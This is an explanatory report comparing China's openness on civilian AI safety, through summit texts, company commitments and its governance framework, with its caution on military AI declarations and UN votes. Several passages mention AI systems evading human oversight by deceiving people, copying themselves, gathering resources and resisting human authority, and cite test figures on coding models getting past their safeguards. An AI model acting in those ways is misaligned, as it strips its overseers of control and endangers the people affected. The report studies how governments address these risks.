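# China's openness on civilian AI safety and its caution on military AI

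## The two kinds of AI diplomacy and who speaks for China

Governments discuss artificial intelligence on two largely separate tracks, civilian AI safety and military AI. Civilian AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control in AI systems outside the armed forces. Military AI covers whatever armed forces do with the technology, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting, weapons and nuclear command. China has been active on both tracks, but it has been more open on civilian safety and more cautious on military AI.

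On 16 February 2023, China was one of about 60 states that endorsed a short Call to Action at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). On 1 November 2023, it signed the Bletchley Declaration, on the dangers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The UK Government (2023), as host, announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed to the declaration. On 10 September 2024, the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, produced a longer military text, the Blueprint for Action, which China did not endorse. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said 61 states supported it. About 30 governments attended without endorsing it, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

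None of the three texts is legally binding. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* describes even the more detailed Blueprint as "legally non-binding". China first endorsed a loose statement on military AI at The Hague, and then a civilian one that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so it has not simply discussed civilian AI and refused to discuss military AI. The puzzle is why, nineteen months after The Hague, it declined to endorse a fuller military statement that was no more binding than the others.

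### One model, two tracks

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) sets out the signatories' concerns about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the best models of the day, along with narrower systems that have dangerous abilities. The signatories worried that people could misuse these models on purpose, or that the models could act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot control. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration has no clause on armed forces, so it neither includes nor excludes them.

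Drafters can also exclude military AI explicitly. In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and CNews in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) both reported that the resolution excludes military applications.

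The *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024), in the version reproduced by Digital Watch, starts instead with military uses of AI. It lists those that deserve most attention: AI-enabled weapons, software that supports decisions in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It also mentions training and logistics.

The Bletchley and Blueprint lists overlap. Both include cyber, and Bletchley's disinformation is closely related to the Blueprint's information operations. Bletchley also lists biotechnology, while the Blueprint lists the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorist groups. The difference lies in who uses the system, which can't be determined from the system itself. For example, a company might train a language model for general sale and check before release whether it will help an amateur grow a pathogen or break into a power grid. That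 check is civilian AI safety. An army staff might then license the same model, or download it if the company has published its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model), and use it to sort intercepted messages or draft an operations plan. That use is military AI even if the model hasn't changed, and the company may never hear of it.

The states that endorsed the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), including China, agreed in clause 17 that developments in AI "take place primarily in the civil domain", and they concluded that companies, universities and civil society had to take part in the discussion of military AI. The Blueprint also addresses the overlap between civilian and military AI. It calls for controls that keep "irresponsible actors" away from dangerous military capabilities without undermining fair access to the benefits of AI in other fields.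 It does not settle who decides which actors are irresponsible, a question that is relevant to China because it is under American export controls on chips.

### What it means to sign, endorse or vote

Journalists use "sign", "endorse" and "back" more or less interchangeably for declarations like these, and the choice matters little. A government tells the host that its name may go on a list. No parliament ratifies the declaration, no inspectors check compliance, and no court can hear a complaint. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) describes the listed states as wanting politicians to pay more attention to responsible uses of AI, and as favouring initiatives that help with this. That is a weak commitment, and much of the Call to Action consists of invitations, including one for states to develop national frameworks for military AI. The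 last clause invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, which a treaty would not do.

A state can therefore endorse a non-binding text and still buy, test and field exactly what it had planned, or follow the text without endorsing it. States refuse to endorse such texts mostly because of how they may be used later. Negotiators tend to start the next text from the wording of the last one, and other governments can cite it. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, called the Blueprint a step up from the Call to Action and identified three of its points as possible material for further norms: human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal review procedures and the governance of data. DW reported that Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, wanted agreed principles partly "to confront countries that break rules". A government that expects to be confronted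 has reason to be careful even with a non-binding text.

A state's absence from a list of signatories is also hard to interpret, because refusals aren't recorded and the state doesn't have to explain itself. In The Hague, twenty of the nations present had not signed by the closing day, and Courthouse News noted that the reasons were not immediately clear. States can also join later, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year late. An absence may therefore reflect an objection, a delay or an unresolved dispute between ministries, and it takes other evidence to tell which.

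In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, a state can vote for a resolution, vote against it, abstain or take no part, and a majority carries the text. Texts on weapons go first through the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports that the committee adopted 63 drafts that year, 49 of them by recorded vote, and that delegations asked for 160 votes on whole proposals or parts of them. Votes on parts let a state oppose one paragraph and still support the resolution as a whole, whereas a state can only join an endorsement list or stay off it. Abstention is even more flexible, since governments abstain for reasons ranging from a mild reservation to a wish not to offend a partner.

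No single state can block a majority in the UN General Assembly. In 2025 the Assembly called for human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. These are all the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty except China. The resolution gave them no new legal duty, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. China has also been outvoted. In October 2026 it was one of seven states that opposed a resolution on nuclear abolition, which 150 supported, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

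Under a consensus rule, by contrast, one objection can stop a text, so an agreement is only as strong as the most reluctant member will accept. The main example is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026, the 128 CCW states agreed to work towards an accord on LAWS by 2028. Nearly 100 of them had wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the compromise leaves open whether any measures will have legal force. A government that prefers to negotiate by consensus may want rules that everybody accepts, or it may want its own veto, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

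### The Chinese bodies involved

Foreign governments meet different Chinese institutions depending on the subject.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and takes the filing that a company must make before it launches a model, while the standards committee that works under it, TC260, writes the technical standards and published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024.
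- The Foreign Ministry states China's position to other governments, and its Department of Arms Control argues that position in disarmament forums such as the CCW and the First Committee.
- The Commerce Ministry conducts trade negotiations, which since September 2026 have included a government dialogue on AI with the United States.
- The Defence Ministry deals with foreign militaries and with the press on military affairs, but it does not command troops.
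- The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

Several of these voices spoke within days of each other during the talks of September 2026. A Commerce Ministry spokesman announced the first session of the AI dialogue as one item in a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry named Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the lead negotiators (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then gave the political message that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Work on crisis communications between the two militaries went forward as a separate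 item, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) also speaks for China on the dangers of frontier models, though its official status is deliberately vague. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines this network of universities and state research institutes, which presented itself in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The association mainly represents China abroad and does not appear to be set up to test models itself. Its membership spans civilian and military work. One member, an industry ministry research centre called CCID, lists among its activities testing services for the military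 industry and the conversion of products from military–civilian innovation.

### Anquan

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection from hostile people or states. In Chinese, food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. Translators have to choose between the two English words, but a document on "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) may concern unintended model behavior, attacks by hackers, text that censors want off the internet, or national security, and quite possibly all of these.

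Translators have rendered *anquan* differently. The official English title of the 2024 Framework uses "safety". Chinese AI companies published a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, and their English version uses "AI safety and security". CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development before *anquan* and calls the body a research network, while its English name puts safety first.

Analysts disagree about how much this matters. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards that the CAC released in March 2025. They require developers to guard against 31 "main *anquan* risks" and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. Some of the risks would be familiar to safety researchers anywhere, but the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Colville concludes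 that political control comes first in the Chinese idea of AI safety, and he warns Western readers not to assume that *anquan* means what they mean by "safety". He is arguing partly against Scott Singer, who had found a "strong similarity" between the companies' pledge and foreign thinking about catastrophic risk.

Actual practice supports both readings. Singer and colleagues report that Chinese institutes test models for output that the government considers damaging to the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The word alone doesn't show which reading applies, so it is safer to go by what a given document requires somebody to do.

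The term *anquan* does not exclude military uses of AI, either. After Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also included a line from the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi spoke of "security risks" and of keeping AI under human control. An English reader cannot tell from "security risks" whether Xi meant accidents, hostile states or weapons.

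### Four accounts of the contrast

Chinese officials explain their caution on military AI by saying that its rules belong in the United Nations and that texts written elsewhere treat countries unequally. China was already recommending the UN route in The Hague, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. A rival explanation is that the PLA is trying to catch up with the United States and has reason to hide both what it can do and what it can't. Other analysts argue that the Chinese bodies in charge of civilian AI gain from engagement abroad, while those in charge of military AI gain very little. Sceptics think there is less to explain, since China has supported some texts on military AI and other powers also guard their military programmes.

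## What China has signed and published on civilian AI safety

All four accounts assume that China has been open on civilian AI safety. Its government, companies and research institutes have signed or published many texts on the subject since 2023, but most contain no duty that an outsider could check. The main exception is a set of commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024. There is no sign that any of the Chinese companies that joined has published its risk thresholds, which was the clearest promise they made.

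### The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China at Bletchley Park. He told the opening session that China would talk to all sides about regulating AI and help work out global governance, according to *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) from RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that his delegation also wanted developing countries to have more of a voice.

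The British hosts were less sure how closely to involve China. On the second day they held a smaller ministerial meeting for "like-minded" participants and left China off the list of participants. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and Britain would not explain why. The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry announced the next day that he had attended the meeting. China's record of openness therefore depends partly on which meetings other governments let it attend and whether they acknowledge its attendance.

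The governments at Bletchley promised to keep cooperating, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write risk-based policies at home and support an international network of safety research. They also accepted that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves each government free to decide that its existing rules are enough. The declaration puts "a particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of the most powerful models and encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but no developer signed it. The governments set up no reporting or review, and the only follow-up they scheduled was another meeting in 2024.

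### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

At the next summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments sought commitments directly from AI developers. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The only Chinese company among them was Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai and makes the GLM family of models.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models. The framework must state the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and what the company will do to stay below them. If it can't stay below them, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to take advice on the thresholds from trusted bodies, including their home governments where appropriate, and to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025.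 The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out these terms. It also includes a statement from Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, who called it "imperative" to develop robust safety measures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, found their names in an update to the British government's list, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That made three Chinese signatories out of twenty. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, whose models are much better known abroad, have not signed.

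METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, keeps a list of the frameworks that signatories have published. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* linked to frameworks from twelve signatories. Six others had published none, ten months after the deadline: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, Inflection AI from the US, Mistral AI from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories had therefore missed the deadline, compared with three of the other seventeen, or five if IBM and Samsung are also counted as missing it.

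Zhipu's position had not changed by the following summer. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts grades nine AI companies. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and lists both Zhipu and Mistral as having signed without publishing. It does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so METR's list remains the better evidence for those two.

The Future of Life Institute found that four companies that did publish, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Its panel gave failing grades to one American, one Chinese and one European company, and concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem. Critics could see that the four companies had changed their pledges because the earlier versions were public, but nobody outside Zhipu can tell whether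 it has thresholds or has changed them.

### The Seoul statement that China did not join

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement that went well beyond Bletchley. They agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk and named capabilities that might cross them. These included the ability to give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by self-copying without permission.

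The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) does not list China as a signatory. Chinese representatives did take part in that day's discussions in Seoul, and Britain said it looked forward to working with them further. China was also not part of the leaders' declaration of 21 May, which came from only ten countries and the European Union, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Nearly all ten were American allies, so China's absence from that declaration is weak evidence of its views on AI safety.

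Most of the Bletchley countries did sign the ministerial statement. The only exceptions were China, Brazil and Ireland, and Ireland is a member of the European Union, which signed.

This complicates the contrast between civilian and military AI. China endorsed the short Call to Action on military AI but not the more detailed Blueprint that followed. Its government had also joined the general declaration on civilian AI at Bletchley. Less than seven months later, in May 2024, it did not join the statement that named particular dangers and called for thresholds. That was four months before the Blueprint, so Beijing may simply be wary of detailed texts that other governments have drafted, whatever the subject.

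The two cases differ somewhat, though. The ministers in Seoul agreed only to work on proposals, which was a light commitment, and China's absence from the list of signatories does not show whether it objected to the content, the process or the other countries on it. What followed also differed, because China soon published its own text on civilian AI, covering much of the same ground.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

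The CAC released the first version of the Framework on 9 September 2024, one day before the REAIM summit produced the Blueprint. The standards committee TC260 led the drafting and gathered comments from companies and researchers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the Framework a "toolbox" and "not a new hard law", and says regulators could later base more detailed rules on it.

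The document sorts risks by source. Some lie in the technology, such as algorithms that nobody can explain, tampered training data and security holes in the systems that run a model. Others come from how people use it, ranging from leaks of confidential data to fraud and the manipulation of public opinion. The document matches these risks with technical remedies and general governance measures, and gives separate advice to model developers, service providers and users.

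The first version already included two extreme dangers. One was that AI could make it easier for people without expert training to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The other was that a future system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The ministers in Seoul had described similar dangers in May, so disbelief in the risks can't explain China's absence from their statement.

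Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, said more about both loss of control and catastrophic misuse. It added preventing loss of control to the Framework's principles and introduced guidelines for trustworthy AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists such guidelines among China's responses to "technological loss of control". On catastrophic misuse, the Future of Life Institute cites Article 4.2.3(e), which recommends strict control and full traceability of how models are used, to prevent anyone from using advanced AI to develop or deploy large-scale lethal weapons.

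That article is the closest the Framework comes to military AI. In context, the article is about misuse, and its remedy is for developers and service providers to track who uses a model and for what, although "deploy" read literally might also cover a state's own arsenal. Neither version of the Framework sets rules for armed forces, which is unsurprising because the internet regulator has no authority over the PLA.

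The Framework has no penalties or inspectors. The Future of Life Institute divides Chinese rules into binding instruments, voluntary technical standards and policy guidance, and it classes Framework 2.0 as policy guidance. It found no binding national law on how developers must treat severe risks, including by restricting access to a model, preventing misuse and producing evidence that the model is safe. The only Chinese rules it found on this were a voluntary risk management standard and the Framework.

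Besides the filing before launch, China binds AI companies through enforceable measures on generative AI services and the labelling of synthetic content. Critics see much of this as information control. None of it explicitly empowers the government to stop a dangerous training run. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers this a gap and wants a law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. *AI Safety in China #24* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports his proposal and adds that the general AI law the government announced in 2023 no longer looks like an urgent priority.

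### The companies' pledge of December 2024 and the tests that followed

Chinese companies also have their own pledge, which an industry association published in December 2024 and revised in July 2025. DeepSeek has signed it but not the Seoul commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is central to such corporate commitments and helps write national AI standards.

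The pledge resembles the Seoul commitments but is weaker. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Seoul commitments were meant to have companies identify their red lines in advance and plan what to do if a model crossed them. The Chinese signatories promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and to outline clearly how they identify and reduce risks. A baseline could serve the same purpose as a threshold, but only if the company writes it down, tests against it and accepts consequences. The Seoul text explicitly requires that someone be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud had published a safety framework by June 2026, so outsiders cannot see what their baselines are.

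The Chinese pledge is more practical in some respects. The signatories promise to detect and deal with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and to encrypt operational data and control access to it. They also promise suitable safeguards for open-source projects. This matters a good deal in China, where leading companies often let anyone download their models. In a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that users can strip the safeguards from such models fairly easily and that a release can't be undone.

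In November 2025 CAICT published test results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The tests covered, among other things, whether the models would help someone attack a computer system. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. Non-experts who asked for attack code in plain language got working code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases the output could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of more sophisticated attempts to get round their safeguards. When testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted in 53.7% of cases.

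These figures are among the best evidence that safety work in China goes beyond declarations. A state think tank measured a specific danger and published unflattering numbers about three of the country's best-known developers. But the evidence is limited, because the models were already available for anyone to download and the tests covered cyberattacks rather than weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. CAICT itself said that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones look more at compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

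### An association, two summits and a proposed organisation

CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on frontier risks, first appeared on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Its leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find the claim credible. CnAISDA's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua University.

Much of the association's influence comes from its members. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has publicly warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Xue Lan, another leading member, advises the State Council. The association gave foreign safety institutes a Chinese group they could talk to outside the United Nations, the forum China usually chooses for AI. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all belong to the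 network and test models, but they were doing that testing before the network existed. The association is not a regulator and can't require a company to submit a model or hold one back.

China also signed the main statement of the Paris summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement dealt largely with access to AI, sustainability and inclusion, so China's signature is weak evidence that it is the more cooperative power. A year later, in New Delhi, both China and the United States endorsed another general declaration. Neither text contains a duty comparable to the one companies accepted in Seoul.

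Premier Li Qiang went further in July 2025, when he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China wanted the organisation to be based. He called for a global framework for AI governance with broad consensus "as soon as possible". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and other official statements as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. It was published by MIRI, an American research institute that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. China's Foreign Ministry had already backed discussion of an international AI institution within the United Nations framework in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh still described the organisation as a proposal in November 2025. Li's offer created no safety duty for Chinese developers, and what the organisation would check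 would depend on the powers governments agreed to give it.

### The vote for a UN scientific panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a 40-member scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI. China voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine did so because it objected to a Russian member. The experts serve for three years. Two are Chinese: Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing.

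This was a recorded vote, so China's position is clear, whereas its absence from the Seoul statement is open to interpretation. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that the United Nations had no business dictating AI governance. But the Associated Press reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia also voted for the panel, so the vote distinguishes China from the United States and almost no other country. Voting for the panel also required little of China, because the panel's job is to assess evidence about AI and the vote committed no government to open its laboratories.

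### Following "loss of control" from Bletchley to Zhipu

The danger that people might lose control of an AI system appears in most of what China has signed and published on civilian AI safety. The record shows how that danger is treated at different levels, from the diplomats' wording down to a single company.

Chinese officials were already talking about loss of control over AI before the Bletchley summit. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Bletchley Declaration was more cautious. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which covers a system that does something other than what people wanted, but it doesn't use the words "loss of control". The governments that signed it promised to study such risks and to encourage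 developers to be transparent about them. They didn't define the point at which a loss of control becomes likely, or say who should act then.

The Framework describes the danger more concretely, as a system that gathers resources, copies itself and resists human authority. A developer could try to test for these behaviors, decide which results would be unacceptable and refuse to release a model that produced them. But the Framework's recommendations are not legally binding, so developers are free to ignore them.

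In a November 2025 report, CAICT researchers ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Loss of control over AGI scored very high on severity but low on the other two, which made it a "medium-low priority". Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking is defensible for an agency that has to deal with this year's products, but it also means that a danger the diplomats treat as grave is a fairly low priority at home.

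Specialists have asked for more. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report came out of the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises. It proposes a United Nations system of early warning and emergency protocols, under which participants would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying models when a catastrophic danger appears. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to it. Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei and ByteDance also contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, which recommends clear red lines for systems that can undermine human control. But these contributions do not bind the employers. MiniMax, for example, had signed the Seoul commitments and still had no framework on METR's list a month later. Concordia AI adds that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI, and it suspects that the interest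 in extreme risks comes from experts rather than political leaders.

Zhipu was the first company in China to sign the Seoul commitments. It was also the only one of the three Chinese companies in the 2026 index to return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute considers it more transparent than its Chinese peers. The index also credits it with useful preparations for incidents and some protection against threats from models that it uses internally. Zhipu's leader, Zhang Peng, was the only leader from the nine graded companies to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

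However, the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from Zhipu and no detailed specification of how its GLM-5 model should behave. The institute's expert panel gave the company an F for existential safety, the same grade as Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The panel criticized the Chinese companies for deferring entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity".

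Zhipu looks to the state for its rules, but the state has issued a recommendation that leaves the details to the company. Deferring to the government would be reasonable if it had specified what to do. Following the Seoul commitments would have filled the gap, since they require Zhipu to set a risk threshold itself and to stop if it can't stay below it. Until Zhipu publishes a threshold, its customers, its rivals and foreign regulators can't check its next model against one.

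## What China has endorsed and refused on military AI

China endorsed the first of the three REAIM texts but not the other two. Its votes at the United Nations look more favourable. In 2025 it voted for a resolution on AI in the military domain and abstained on two related resolutions, one on AI in nuclear command and one on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against all three.

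The table sets China's choices beside American ones. The figures in brackets are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Date | Text | Forum | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action | REAIM, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| February 2023, revised November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | US-led list of endorsers | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
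| November 2023 | Resolution on LAWS (164–5–8) | First Committee | Abstained | Voted for |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | REAIM, Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Resolution on military AI (165–2–6) | First Committee | Neither opposed nor abstained | Voted for |
| October 2025 | Resolution on AI in nuclear command (115–8–44) | First Committee | Abstained | Voted against |
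| November 2025 | Resolution on military AI (163–5–5) | First Committee | Voted for | Voted against |
| November 2025 | Resolution on LAWS (156–5–8) | First Committee | Abstained | Voted against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration | REAIM, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| November 2026 | Two-year mandate on LAWS | CCW | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |

### From the Call to Action to the Blueprint

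About 60 of the 96 states present in Seoul endorsed the Blueprint. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that the first summit was mostly about creating a shared understanding and that governments were now "getting more towards action". Four of the Blueprint's subjects are examples of this move towards action, and each is a possible reason for China's refusal.

The Call to Action has no clause on nuclear weapons. The Blueprint calls for human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, a formula France and the United Kingdom had already adopted as national policy. Two months after the Seoul summit, China accepted narrower wording in a statement with the United States, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial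 intelligence* (2025) quotes both the French and British policies and the statement by China and the United States.

The two wordings differ in practice. Suppose a country's software scans satellite and radar data and warns commanders of incoming missiles. Under the wording China accepted, a person must decide whether to fire back, but the software could produce the warning by itself. Under the Blueprint's wording, people must also be involved in producing the warning, because it informs the decision. A state that wants to automate its early warning would have a reason to prefer the narrower wording. China's public statements don't show that this clause was why it didn't endorse the Blueprint, but the clause is the clearest substantive difference between the Blueprint and what China has accepted elsewhere.

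The Blueprint is also more specific about risk assessment than the Call to Action. The states that endorsed the Call to Action recognised that an army could adopt AI too late and fall behind, or too early and cause harm by accident, and they wanted to exchange lessons on reducing such risks. Brekelmans said the Blueprint covered the kinds of risk assessment that states should make and the conditions they should attach to the use of AI, such as human control. It also deals with legal reviews and safeguards against malfunction. A government that endorses such a list can expect other governments to ask which items it carries out.

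Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make one country's armed forces less alarming to another, such as giving notice of an exercise or exchanging information on safety procedures. The Call to Action encourages states to share good practices in general terms, while the Blueprint presents confidence-building measures as a way to manage the risks of military AI. The Blueprint doesn't oblige states to disclose anything, but a state that endorses it accepts that some openness about its military AI is desirable, which may be harder for China to accept than any of the principles.

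The Blueprint's clause on the spread of weapons of mass destruction is the least likely obstacle to China's endorsement. The Call to Action does not cover the subject, but China's own AI Safety Governance Framework warns of the same danger.

China could not endorse three of these clauses and reject the fourth. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research called the Blueprint an incremental step but told Lee that going "too fast, too soon" risked driving many countries away. About 30 of the governments that came to Seoul, including China, did not endorse the Blueprint.

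### The American declaration and the A Coruña summit

At the summit in The Hague in February 2023, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The non-binding declaration asks states to review new weapons for compliance with the law of war, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train the people who operate the systems and test those systems throughout their service. It also asks states to ensure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

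The first version of the declaration included a clause on human control over nuclear weapons use, worded much like the one later included in the Blueprint. Washington dropped the clause from the revised version of November 2023, but China still didn't endorse the declaration. A nuclear clause therefore can't be China's only reason for declining to endorse such documents. American authorship may have been reason enough in this case, since a rival gains little by endorsing a US policy document.

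The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its declaration was endorsed by 35 of the 85 states present, or about 41%, down from roughly 63% in Seoul. Neither China nor the United States endorsed it. China has now endorsed one of the three REAIM texts, and the United States has endorsed two.

### The UN resolutions on AI in the military domain

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, also took military AI to the UN General Assembly. Their first draft resolution, in 2024, listed several dangers that are also in the Blueprint, including arms races, miscalculation and the spread of military AI to non-state actors. It encouraged states to address these dangers and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views, with a focus on areas other than LAWS. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of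 Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* gives the First Committee's vote as 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions. It lists North Korea and Russia as the opponents and names the six states that abstained. China is in neither group, so it either voted for the draft or did not vote.

China's position in 2025 is certain because the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) lists every country's vote. China voted for that year's resolution on military AI and for all 14 paragraphs on which delegations had requested separate votes. The United States voted for one of those paragraphs, opposed eight and abstained on five. It then opposed the whole resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the text by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

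The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the U.S. delegation as explaining that the new resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance.

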